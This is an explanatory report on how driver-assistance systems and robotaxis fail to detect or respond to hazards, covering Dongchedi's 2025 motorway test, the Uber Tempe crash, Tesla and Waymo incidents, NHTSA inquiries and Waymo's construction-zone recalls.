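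## Tests of production cars on closed roads

Tests of production cars include the brakes, tyres and commercial software that simulators and recorded scenes leave out. In July 2025 the Chinese car-media platform Dongchedi, owned by TikTok's parent company ByteDance, published a film of such a test. In it, 36 models from more than 20 brands encountered staged hazards on a real motorway with their driver assistance on.

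### Six scenes at motorway speed

Dongchedi closed a 15 km stretch of two-lane motorway and set up mannequins, cones, a dummy car, a foam truck and a dummy boar. Other cars drove nearby in most scenes. Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* notes that using a real motorway has an advantage, because some makers restrict certain functions to public roads or motorways, and these might not run on a test track as they do for customers. Visor's *Someone conducted the mother of all self-driving tech tests* gives the speed as about 120 km/h. Test drivers appear to have kept their hands on the wheel throughout, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Outperforms Rivals In China’s Toughest Test Yet*.

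Most of the pass rates below come from *Massive safety test of Chinese vehicles examined 36 cars* (Thompson, 2025), which takes them from the YouTuber Wheelsboy's walkthrough of the film.

| Scene | What the car met | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden car | The vehicle ahead changes lane late and reveals a stationary car, with traffic to the left | 14% (5 cars) |
| Work zone | Signs, mannequins and a closed lane at short notice | 7 cars |
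| Work zone with truck, at night | A parked truck sticks out into the lane that is still open | 47% |
| Crashed car, at night | An unlit car stands across two lanes | 27% |
| Entrance ramp | A car joins and cuts straight across to the left lane, where a guard rail leaves no room to move over | 4 or 5 cars (estimate) |
| Boar | A dummy boar runs across the road | 1 car |

The estimate for the entrance ramp comes from the total number of passes. ChinaEVHome's *Dongchedi's ADAS Test Sparks Heated Debate* (2025) reports 44 passes in 183 motorway runs of cars with advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS), or 24%. If all 36 cars drove both night scenes, the pass rates of 47% and 27% correspond to 17 passes and 9 or 10 passes. Subtracting these and the passes in the other three scenes from 44 leaves 4 or 5 for the entrance ramp, provided that Thompson's lists of successful cars are complete.

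Electrek's headline speaks of 216 crashes, but 216 is simply 36 cars times six scenes. Only 139 runs ended in a failure.

### Two Teslas and everyone else

Tesla's Model 3 and Model X each passed five of the six scenes. The Model 3 hit the boar, which only the Model X avoided, and the Model X drove into the work zone. All other brands scored well below Tesla. The XPeng G6, Denza Z9 GT, Luxeed R7 and Aito M9 each passed three scenes, and 15 models passed none, according to Luo (2025), in *Chinese Car Media Organizes ADAS Test, Triggering Safety Debate and Industry Response*.

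Both Teslas rely on cameras alone, and several of the cars they beat also had lidar. One of the lidar cars, the Leapmotor C10, drove into the back of the truck at night, when lidar should have had an advantage. Even with good lidar data, the software has to decide that the truck blocks the lane and brake in time. The test is weak evidence on whether lidar helps, because the cars also differed in software, brakes and training data, and none of the scenes took place in heavy rain or fog.

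Cars from the same brand often behaved differently. Three models from the Huawei-backed brand Aito were tested. The M9, which has the brand's most sophisticated system, passed three of six scenes, the M8 passed one of six, and the cheaper M7 passed two of five. (Visor lists the M8 with one of five.) The M7 passed the scene with the truck, which the M9 failed.

Dongchedi also ran 26 of the cars through nine city scenes, including a roundabout, a U-turn and an aggressive electric bike. They passed 103 of 233 runs, or 44%. When a child dummy ran into the road, 58% of the cars stopped safely. The Model X again did best, passing eight of the nine scenes, but the Model 3 passed only five. *Real-World ADAS Tests On Chinese Highways And Urban Roads* (Keran, 2025) ranks the Wey Lanshan third on the motorway, but the car was among the weakest in the city. A car's motorway result was therefore a poor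 predictor of how it would handle pedestrians and bikes.

### What can be seen from outside the car

The film gives some clues about which of the three faults occurred. Electrek describes many cars that swerved towards a neighbouring lane with traffic in it, then came back before braking. A car that swerves has detected something in its path, so these crashes were probably not failures to detect the obstacle. The car either failed to detect the traffic beside it or planned a bad manoeuvre. At 120 km/h, a car travels about a third of its stopping distance in each second it spends on that manoeuvre.

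The Xiaomi SU7's crash into the hidden car also seems to involve more than a failure to detect it. The SU7 indicated that it was activating automatic emergency braking, stopped slowing for a few moments, then braked again and hit the car. Its perception system may have briefly lost the stationary car, or two functions may have issued conflicting commands. Electrek noted that some cars that had done well in Dongchedi's earlier emergency-braking tests did worse here, with the full driver assistance running. This is consistent with a conflict between functions, but the scenes were also harder.

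Other cars did not react at all. They may have failed to detect the obstacle, or detected it and treated it as a false alarm. In two of the scenes, the test car approached a stationary car at high speed, and Ford's adaptive cruise control is designed to ignore stationary cars in that situation. Some of the tested cars may have had a similar rule, but their behaviour alone cannot confirm it.

Late braking is just as ambiguous. Electrek writes that the Model 3 recognised the boar but did not slow fast enough. A car travelling at 120 km/h that starts braking 60 metres before the boar, at the 7 m/s² assumed earlier, hits it at about 59 km/h. The car might have braked that late because it detected the boar only 77 metres away and took half a second to respond. Or it might have detected the boar at 110 metres, early enough to stop, but taken a second and a half to respond. Both cases would look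 the same on film, although the first calls for better perception and the second for a faster decision.

In the film, the traffic-safety researcher Lu Guangquan says that a learned driving model "knows how to drive but not why", so engineers cannot trace a mistake to a faulty rule. He argues that rule-based models would provide stronger failsafes. A rule against changing lanes while the next lane is occupied would help with the cars that swerved into traffic, but rules would do little for a car that did not detect the boar.

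### One attempt per scene

Dongchedi gave each car one attempt at each scene. At the usual 95% confidence level, one pass rules out only true success rates below 5%, and one failure rules out only rates above 95%.

Adding up a car's results over all its scenes helps a little. The ranges below are calculated as if the scenes were equally hard. Some were harder than others, so the real uncertainty about any one scene is larger.

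| Car | Passed | True success rates consistent with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3, Tesla Model X | 5 of 6 | 36% to 99.6% |
| Aito M9 | 3 of 6 | 12% to 88% |
| Aito M7 | 2 of 5 | 5% to 85% |
| Aito M8 | 1 of 6 | 0.4% to 64% |

The Aito M9 and M8 may perform equally well. Together they passed four of 12 runs, and if they were equally good, chance alone would split those passes three to one or more unevenly about 55% of the time. Visor infers from such differences that software tuning plays a massive role. Electrek suspects that some systems just had a good or a bad day, and there were too few runs to rule that out.

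Luck could also explain why only the Model X avoided the boar. If 20 cars had attempted that scene, each with a 5% chance of success, there would be a 64% chance that at least one succeeded. Tesla's overall lead is much harder to explain by chance. The other 34 cars passed 34 of 171 runs, or 20%. If the two Teslas had the same 20% chance in each run, the probability of passing at least ten of their 12 runs would be less than 1 in 200,000. This calculation assumes independent runs and comparable conditions, and it doesn't explain why Tesla did better.

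To show with 95% confidence that a car passes a scene at least 90% of the time, a tester needs 29 passes in a row. Testing 36 cars in six scenes to this standard would take 6,264 runs. Dongchedi completed 183, which wrecked dummies and damaged cars.

A single failure can still be strong evidence against a claim of high reliability. If a system avoided stationary cars 99.9% of the time, the chance of it failing its only attempt would be one in a thousand. The 139 failures are therefore much stronger evidence for Dongchedi's general warning that drivers cannot rely on the car to handle such scenes than for any ranking of the cars.

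### Unequal conditions

Not every car drove every scene. Dongchedi sent only the best car of each brand into some of the harder scenes, such as the entrance ramp, and other cars missed scenes because of damage. The Mercedes C-Class lost its radar sensor when it hit the boar. In Visor's tallies, cars made four, five or six attempts, so their pass rates are hard to compare. The Nio ES6 passed one of four and the Li Auto L6 one of six, but the ES6 would have had the same pass rate as the L6 if it had driven two more scenes and failed both. The 24% average would also probably be lower if the weaker cars had driven the hardest scenes.

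Critics quoted by ChinaEVHome complained that speed and following distance varied between models. In the scene with the hidden car, a small change in distance could decide the result. If the vehicle ahead swerves away 60 metres before the stationary car and the test car is following 30 metres behind, the test car has 90 metres in which to stop. With the half-second delay used above, it hits the obstacle at about 33 km/h. If it had followed at 50 metres, it would have stopped with 14 metres to spare. Dongchedi's test driver often remarked that the cars followed too closely. If the driver assistance chose the gap, a short one is a fault of the system and should count in the result, but if the testers chose it, the result is weaker evidence about the car.

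The test speed was also demanding. According to Thompson, Wheelsboy noted that the cars were travelling faster than 120 km/h, the maximum speed at which carmakers in China claim their emergency braking works. But such speeds are legal on Chinese motorways, where owners will use driver assistance.

The software version on each car is also uncertain. Electrek says the two Teslas may have had different versions, though it doubts that a single update would change much. Later updates may have changed how any of the cars behave, so the results describe the cars as they were in mid-2025.

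### The makers' response and Dongchedi's defence

Few carmakers criticized the test in detail. Harmony Intelligent Mobility Alliance, the Huawei-backed group that includes Aito and Luxeed, said it had seen the "test" (its quotation marks) and declined to comment. NIO, XPeng and Li Auto had not responded publicly when ChinaEVHome's *Tesla Responds to Dongchedi Test* (2025) appeared. Bloggers made more specific objections. They alleged that testers had interfered with some runs or blocked sensors, and that some scenes were too extreme to occur in ordinary driving.

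Dongchedi replied that it had tested all the cars under standardised conditions, that the results applied only to the scenes shown, and that it had not meant to rank brands. Dongchedi also complained that people had misused the videos to spread false claims, according to KrASIA's *Dongchedi defends assisted driving tests*. The state broadcaster CCTV first presented the footage as a joint project with Dongchedi and later removed its name from the post, according to Luo.

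Li Nan, a former executive at the phone maker Meizu, defended the loose controls, arguing that real driving is too chaotic for a tester to control every variable and that an "unfair" test may reflect what users encounter. This is a good reason to test varied scenes but a weaker reason to vary them between cars, since a tester can pick many gaps and speeds at random and give every car the same set.

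An executive at Voyah, a carmaker that did not take part, said the test had exposed an industry-wide weakness in recognising non-standard obstacles, and called for mandatory national standards. Elon Musk wrote that Tesla had come top even though laws against exporting data had left it without local training data, and that it was adding data from its simulator and test tracks to reach six out of six. If Tesla trains on close copies of these six scenes, a perfect score in a repeat would show much less about how its cars handle unfamiliar hazards. Testers could check how the cars handle such hazards by replacing the boar with a deer or a rolling tyre.

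### What safety bodies test

Official programmes use fixed procedures, so a maker can change its software, have the car retested and compare the results. Euro NCAP, the European car-safety organisation, has graded driver assistance separately from its crash ratings since 2020. Euro NCAP's *Nissan Qashqai and VW ID.5 Excel in Highway Assist* (2022) describes critical motorway scenes, typically with a vehicle that cuts in ahead of the car or one that pulls out of its lane. The second type resembles Dongchedi's hidden-car scene.

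Euro NCAP (2024) divides the grade into two parts. Assistance Competence weighs how much help the system gives against how well it keeps drivers engaged and aware of its limits. Safety Backup covers what the car does to avoid a collision in a critical situation. In October 2024, the BYD ATTO 3 scored 55% for Assistance Competence and 35% for Safety Backup and was graded "Not Recommended". Its system had failed to respond properly when approaching other cars or motorcycles, or when the driver was unresponsive. Euro NCAP's *BYD improves Assisted Driving system* (2025) reported that by September 2025 the latest cars had a grade of "Good" and earlier ones had been improved. The original failures show that a car can have serious gaps even with everyday road users.

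Tesla's standing was quite different in Euro NCAP's tests. Seven weeks before Dongchedi released its film, *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems* (2025) graded the Model S only "Moderate", along with the Volvo EX30 and the MG ZS. The Kia EV3, Porsche Macan, Renault 5 and Toyota bZ4X were all "Very Good". These grades are compatible with Dongchedi's results because the models and markets differed, and because Dongchedi scored whether a car got past the obstacle, while Euro NCAP also scores how the system keeps the driver involved. A buyer therefore can't tell from Euro NCAP's combined grade whether a car will stop for an animal.

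In Southeast Asia, ASEAN NCAP's *IVASA Test Protocol for Intelligent Driving* (2026) requires testers to record the car's motion at least 50 times a second, with errors of no more than 0.1 km/h in speed and, outside tunnels, 0.1 metres in distance. Such data would settle disputes about unequal speeds and gaps. They would also show, to within a few hundredths of a second, when a car began to brake, but not when its perception system first registered the obstacle. The protocol also rules out testing in heavy rain, snow or blowing dust.

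Its companion, ASEAN NCAP's *IVASA Evaluation Protocol for Intelligent Driving* (2026), scores a drive on public roads, on a motorway or in a city, out of 100 points. On the motorway, stop-and-go driving in congested traffic is worth up to 16 points. Public roads have real queues and impatient drivers, which are difficult to stage. Testers still need a closed road for rare obstacles, such as a dummy boar crossing the road, because staging these in public traffic would be irresponsible.

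The Beijing Municipal Administration for Market Regulation's draft standard for such sites, *Technical specification for closed test site of intelligent connected vehicle*, includes groups of tests for recognising and responding to road infrastructure and obstacles, for recognising and responding to pedestrians and vehicles, and for emergency avoidance. An appendix covers methods for testing at night and in special weather. The names of the tests refer to both recognition and response, which Dongchedi's film could not distinguish.

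## Crashes with unexpected objects, animals and people

Crashes on public roads involve hazards that no tester thought of staging. A detailed record of one crash can show how the system failed, from the first sensor reading to the last brake command, but not how often such failures occur, because it doesn't include the similar hazards that cars passed safely. The records also vary in quality. Federal investigators had second-by-second data from the car for one crash, while for others the only record is a passenger's video or a neighbour's Facebook post.

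### A pedestrian with a bicycle in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a modified Volvo XC90 with one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. The data that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained from it contained no reports of sensor faults. The car was going about 45 mph (72 km/h) on a dry road with street lighting. Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times.

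Radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was still about 108 metres away. Uber capped its software's braking at 7 m/s², the same figure as in the earlier examples. At that rate, with half a second's delay, the car could have stopped in about 38 metres, but the software instead kept changing its classification of her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
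|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
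| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from a goal typical of its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was usually to continue along that lane. Whenever the software changed an object's class, it treated the object as new and discarded its previous positions.

Estimating velocity requires at least two positions. A person walking at 1.5 metres per second moves 75 cm in half a second, and from that movement software can project that she will be 4.5 metres further across the road three seconds later. Each time the software changed the woman's class, it reduced her history to a single position, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a class lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software used the goal assigned to that class and predicted that she would move along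 the left lane instead of across the road.

Uber's software had an "unknown" label, which a closed-set network lacks, but the label did not help because the software gave unknown objects no goal, treated them as stationary, and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. Flagging an unknown object is of little use if the planner treats it as stationary. The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, and the NTSB found that its design had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

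The software planned a path around her 1.5 seconds before impact, but 0.3 seconds later that path was no longer clear. It then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. By the end of the delay, the software could no longer prevent a crash within its braking limits, and its design did not allow full braking just to reduce the force of an impact. The car sounded an alert, began to slow gradually and hit her at 39 mph.

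According to the record, the software detected the woman but misjudged her path for more than four seconds, and its braking rules then produced the wrong action. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, and with that limit in place, the car would still have hit her at 30 mph or more even without the one-second delay.

Harder braking might have saved her even at that stage. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because it and Uber's system could send conflicting brake commands. Volvo simulated what its system would have done in 20 variations of the woman's movement. The system avoided her in 17, often because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result.

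The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the force of the impact. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from six seconds until about one second before impact.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes. According to Fortune (2019), the company told investigators that the new version would have identified the woman and started braking more than four seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had already studied this crash, so the claim is weak evidence of how the software would handle an unfamiliar scene.

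### People hidden from the sensors

In San Francisco in 2023, another car struck a pedestrian and threw her under a Cruise robotaxi, which dragged her 20 feet. William Riggs, an autonomous-vehicle researcher, told Popular Science that the robotaxi had no camera underneath and that its makers had never thought of looking for a person there. By his account, the robotaxi failed to detect her, and a better classifier would not have helped without a sensor covering that area.

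In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, according to the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026). The agency opened an investigation.

Cameras and lidar cannot detect a child hidden behind an SUV, so late detection alone would not show a perception fault. But it was drop-off time, and a crossing guard, other children and several double-parked vehicles were nearby, so a careful driver would have slowed down before the child came into view. If the car did not, its software either misjudged the scene or interpreted it correctly but set too high a speed.

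### Debris, posts and a patrol car

In 2025, a Tesla fan and a friend tried to cross the United States in a Model Y using Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's most advanced driver assistance system. *Tesla Fan Attempts Coast-To-Coast FSD Drive* (Dnistran, 2025) reports that the car hit a metal ramp on the road after about 60 miles. It was travelling at roughly 75 mph (121 km/h) and did not brake or swerve. The impact broke a suspension bracket, and the repair estimate exceeded $22,000. Most of that was to replace the battery, which had developed a fault before the crash.

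Electrek's *Tesla influencers tried Elon Musk’s coast-to-coast self-driving, crashed before 60 miles* (2025) notes that the passenger spotted the debris, a ramp, well ahead, while the driver had his hands off the wheel until the last second. An attentive driver could have avoided it. The occupants' own video shows no sign that the car detected the ramp, but the software might have registered something and dismissed it as a false alarm or as flat enough to drive over. Only Tesla's logs could show whether it did.

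The crash does not appear to be unique. According to Jalopnik, the car-review company Edmunds found that a 2026 Model Y would not avoid debris, so its tester had to steer around it. AMCI Testing had driven a Tesla with FSD for over 1,000 miles the year before. Guy Mangiamele of the firm, quoted by Dnistran, said the system could handle a situation many times, often at the same spot, and then fail the next time. A driver who has watched the car pass debris safely several times may therefore trust the system too much.

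TechRadar's *Tesla’s Robotaxi gets caught crashing through bollards* describes a passenger's video of a Tesla robotaxi in Austin in 2026. The car creeps towards plastic posts, backs up, creeps forward again and drives through them. The hesitation suggests that the software had detected an obstacle. It may then have misjudged the posts as something it could drive through, or planned badly. A remote operator may also have made the final decision by approving the manoeuvre.

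TechRadar suspects Tesla's mapping more than its sensors, because the posts had been there since at least February 2024 and Tesla, unlike Waymo, does not use detailed maps. A map would have helped, but the posts were in plain view and the car was moving at walking pace, so it had plenty of time to stop. A human driver would normally have gone around them.

In October 2026, a Tesla in Fairfield, California, drove through a motorway closure marked by cones and flares and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said that he had been asleep with FSD on. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) notes that investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active. Without the car's logs, the crash cannot be attributed to the software, let alone to a perception failure.

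### Waymo's safety recalls over chains, gates and poles

Despite their lidar and radar, Waymo's cars hit chains, gates and similar barriers 16 times between 2022 and late 2024, according to Carrier Management. Nobody was hurt. In a letter to Waymo, NHTSA wrote that several collisions under investigation involved clearly visible objects that a competent driver should avoid.

Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles in May 2025, but it had already updated all of them by 26 December 2024 (NHTSA, 2025). According to the filing quoted in Carscoops' *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Kept Hitting Objects You See But They Don’t*, Waymo had identified the problem itself and was working on updates before NHTSA's inquiry began. Waymo gave no cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, so the report does not show whether the cars failed to detect the barriers or misjudged them.

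Chains are hard to detect. At 20 metres, a chain 2 cm thick is only 2 pixels high in an image from the example camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels. Lidar beams spaced at 0.2° are 7 cm apart at that distance, so a level chain falls between two rows of beams about 70% of the time. A sagging chain crosses more rows but returns only scattered points, which software could mistake for noise.

Gates pose another problem because they are fixed to the ground but still move. In August 2024, a Waymo car in Scottsdale, Arizona, slowed and steered left while passing a closing gate, but the gate touched its front right sensor at 1 mph. The car had clearly detected the gate, so Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Report 30270-8357* suggests that it misjudged the gap or the gate's movement. In NHTSA's *Report 30270-8602*, another gate in Scottsdale began to close as a Waymo car approached and struck the side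 of the car at 10 mph. A careful driver might have waited in both cases, although in the second the driver would have had to anticipate that an open gate was about to close.

An earlier safety recall covered 672 vehicles and followed a collision with a utility pole in 2024, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell (2025). Waymo explained that its software had given the pole too low a damage score, a measure of how harmful a collision with it would be, and that its map had omitted the hard edge of the roadway. On that account, the car detected the pole, so more lidar would not have corrected the score.

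The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025) reports that NHTSA cited both safety recalls when it closed its investigation in July 2025. Calculating a failure rate from the 16 barrier collisions would require the number of chains and gates that Waymo's cars passed safely over the same period.

### Deer, kangaroos, pets and a duck

In 2024, a Tesla owner published dashcam footage of his Model 3 hitting a deer standing in the road. He said FSD was on, and the car did not brake or swerve. The engineer Sayan Mitra told Popular Science that a small grey deer on grey pavement, aligned with the road markings, probably gave the network few features to detect. Mitra and another outside expert, Riggs, also thought that Tesla might not have trained its network on enough deer in that position. The footage is consistent with a failure to detect the deer,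 but both explanations are the experts' inferences.

A system can also detect an animal but misjudge its distance. In 2017, Volvo's technical manager in Australia said that the company's animal-detection system did this with hopping kangaroos because it used the ground as a reference. If a camera 1.4 metres above the road views a kangaroo 50 metres away with its feet 50 cm in the air, the feet line up with asphalt 78 metres away (50 × 1.4 / 0.9). Software that assumes the feet are on the ground would therefore see the animal appear to leap 28 metres farther away and then return. Lidar, radar or a pair of cameras can avoid the error by measuring distance without that assumption.

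Two collisions in San Francisco in late 2025 drew wide attention to animals and robotaxis. In the first, a Waymo car killed a cat that lived in a neighbourhood shop. Waymo said that the cat had darted under the car as it was pulling away from a stop. Surveillance footage later showed a woman crouching beside the car, trying to coax the cat out. A human driver could not have seen beneath the car either, but an attentive one would probably have taken the woman's behaviour as a warning and waited. A car could have detected her without understanding why she was there.

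Weeks later, another Waymo car hit a dog while carrying children (Landymore, 2026, *Self-Driving Car Runs Down Mother Duck Taking Care of Her Eggs*). Waymo described the dog as small and unleashed. Public accounts do not establish how far ahead of the car the dog entered the road, which largely determines whether any driver could have stopped in time.

At 40 km/h, a robotaxi that responds in half a second needs about 14 metres to stop, and a human driver who takes one and a half seconds needs about 25. If a dog runs out 20 metres ahead, a robotaxi that detects it immediately can stop in time but the human driver can't, and at 10 metres neither can. According to Popular Science, Waymo called an earlier dog's death "unavoidable". That is plausible if the dog appeared at the last moment, but checking it requires the car's speed and the distance at which the dog first came into view.

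The duck that an Avride car killed in Austin in 2026 was probably easier to avoid. Lewis Pierce, a resident, said that the car did not slow down and that the person in the driver's seat was not touching the wheel. He also said that the car had run a stop sign, but Avride denied this, citing the vehicle's data. The company said it was investigating and would temporarily keep its cars off the roads around the lake.

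At 20 metres, a duck 30 cm tall would be 30 pixels high in the example camera's image, so resolution is unlikely to explain the failure at low speed. If the duck was already on the road, as Pierce's account suggests, an attentive driver could probably have stopped. Avride's response concerned the stop sign, and the record does not show whether the software missed the duck or detected it and treated it as unimportant.

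Press coverage is also a poor guide to how often these collisions happen. Neighbours knew both the cat and the duck, but a stray killed at night might never appear in any record, whether a computer or a person was driving.

### Cameras alone or with lidar and radar

In October 2026, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said animals were the main reason the company's robotaxis in Austin did not run all night. He wrote that the company was trying to avoid "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark", as quoted in Potter's *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*. Tesla had just extended the service's closing time from 10 to 11 p.m.

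Musk maintains that cameras can solve the problem because they work very well in the dark when software uses photon counts. Physics gives this argument some support. Photons arrive at random, so the count in a pixel that receives 100 on average typically varies by about 10. If asphalt yields 100 photons per pixel and a slightly paler kitten yields 110, the difference is lost in the noise of a single pixel. For a kitten that covers 100 pixels, averaging the counts reduces the noise to about 1 photon, a tenth of the difference. Software that uses the raw counts could therefore detect an animal that a person looking at the finished picture would miss.

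But the advantage shrinks quickly with distance. At twice the distance, the kitten covers a quarter as many pixels, and each pixel receives about a quarter as much headlamp light. The difference is then only two and a half times the noise, not including any electronic noise in the camera. Photon counting also doesn't help if the kitten and the tarmac reflect exactly the same amount of light.

Musk's best argument against more sensors is that they can disagree. In messages to Electrek's editor, he wrote that vision had become so good that radar "actually reduces signal/noise", according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026). For example, a radar echo from a bridge can conflict with a camera's view of a clear road beneath it. Independent tests support this concern. In the *ReinSeg* experiments, badly controlled fusion of lidar and cameras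 did worse than lidar alone. In Dongchedi's test, a camera-only Tesla was the only car to avoid the dummy boar.

Musk conceded in the same exchange that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said no such radar existed. Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla, says these radars are now widely available. If so, his objection to ordinary radar is no longer enough to justify leaving radar out.

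The best argument for lidar is that it supplies its own light and measures shape directly, so it can detect a kitten even if the kitten is the same colour as the road. At 15 metres, about the distance needed to stop from 40 km/h, beams 0.2° apart are 5 cm apart, so roughly three rows would hit a kitten 15 cm tall. The kitten is a small target, but its height distinguishes it from flat tarmac. At motorway stopping distances, it could fall between the rows, like the toy at 96 metres.

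Waymo's newest system combines 13 cameras with four lidars and six radars. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, argues that the safety of camera-only systems levels off too early, even with more miles and training. This claim is stronger than saying lidar helps, and proving it would require comparing how camera-only and multi-sensor systems improve over time. Cost has become a weaker objection to lidar, since the carmaker Rivian says it costs a few hundred dollars per vehicle.

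The case for lidar is strong in Musk's kitten example, because the likely fault is failing to detect the animal at all. But this cannot settle the wider dispute, because the cars in the Tempe crash and Waymo's utility pole collision had lidar, and their software still misjudged what the sensors had registered.

Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces Tesla's November 2026 release notes, which list improvements in its camera system's detection of small animals, debris and chains. Tesla also reports a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions. That figure covers every kind of critical intervention, so it does not show how much detection of small animals at night has improved.

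### The federal inquiry into Tesla in poor visibility

NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's software can tell when glare, fog or dust has impaired its cameras, and whether it warns the driver in time. This question is narrower than whether cameras are sufficient, because a camera-only car could be acceptably safe in fog if it reliably recognised the problem and handed control to the driver early enough. A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so it would have to slow down or stop.

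NHTSA opened its inquiry into Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four crashes. By March 2026, it had identified nine, including one fatal crash. It found in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) that the software had not detected common conditions that impaired the cameras, or had not alerted the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses also revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. These records suggest that FSD failed both to see what was ahead and to recognise that its cameras were impaired.

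Tesla began developing an update to its detection of impaired visibility in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA suspects that the list of crashes is incomplete, because limitations in Tesla's data and labelling prevented the company from identifying all such crashes consistently.

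In March 2026, the agency upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). Electrek describes this as the last stage before the agency closes a case or presses for a safety recall. In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for technical details of its photon-counting update and for everything related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers the document relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system.

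The document is not public. Electrek infers from its title that it almost certainly shows radar detecting things that cameras miss, which is a reasonable guess, but the title does not show which conditions Tesla tested or how large any benefit was. On 6 August, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the questions, including the one about this document. The investigation was still open in October, when Musk made his remark about kittens.

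## Closed ramps, crowded entrances and flooded roads

A self-driving car can also fail when all its sensors work and nothing solid is in its lane, because the road is closed, congested or flooded. The software then has to work out what a row of cones, a line of cars or standing water means for its route. Waymo's 2026 safety recalls are a detailed public record of such failures, many of them on freeways.

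### Thirteen entries into closed zones

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that the company's managers expected different edge cases there and mentioned construction and police activity. Closures were therefore a known problem, unlike the surprises that worry Koopman.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives Waymo's account of what followed. In Phoenix, cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its awareness of closures and its response to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where work was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and in June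 it recalled 3,871 vehicles.

Twelve of the 13 events happened on two days. If the cars on each day met the same closure, shared software would produce this clustering, because every car would repeat the first one's mistake. A fault that looks rare across a whole fleet can therefore send several cars towards the same road crew within hours.

Elliot Slade, a Bay Area passenger, posted that his car had accelerated to highway speed among construction trucks while police chased it. SFist's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Freeway Service After Weird Construction Zone Incident Goes Viral* (2026) quotes him as writing that the car "blasted through cones", but Waymo's filing describes cars passing between the cones.

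### Recognition and priority

Waymo said that in the Bay Area events, its software failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. It did not name those hazards or specify which cause applied to which car.

The Phoenix events look more like recognition failures. The cameras may have missed the signs, or the software may have read them without linking them to the ramp the car was about to take.

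The cars in the Bay Area probably detected the cones as obstacles, since they drove between them. If cones stand 12 metres apart, the gap is about six times as wide as a car, and a free-space detector would correctly mark it as clear. Only the pattern shows that the lane is closed, and a driver has to know that a line of cones marks a barrier.

Recognition and priority also interact, because the earlier trade-off between needless stops and collisions applies to closures too. If the software treats entering a closed lane as ten times as bad as stopping in fast traffic, but estimates only a 5% chance that the lane is closed, the car keeps going. Engineers could reasonably blame either the estimate or the weighting, which may be why Waymo wrote "and/or".

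Waymo's update improves the recognition of construction zones and gives them more weight relative to other hazards. It also slows the car when the software detects that it may be in such a zone. This helps even if the software is unsure, because a slower car needs less distance to stop. With the delay and braking assumed in earlier examples, a car needs about 75 metres to stop from 105 km/h but only 21 metres from 50 km/h.

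Waymo began installing the update on 16 June, began returning cars to freeways on 25 June and finished the installation by 29 June. Public rides resumed on 29 July, starting in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

### Eleven more entries

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes after the update, between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars could operate, to reduce their exposure to closures. Three days later, three cars drove into lanes marked as closed by cones (Infobae, *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU*, 2026). None of the 11 incidents caused a collision or an injury.

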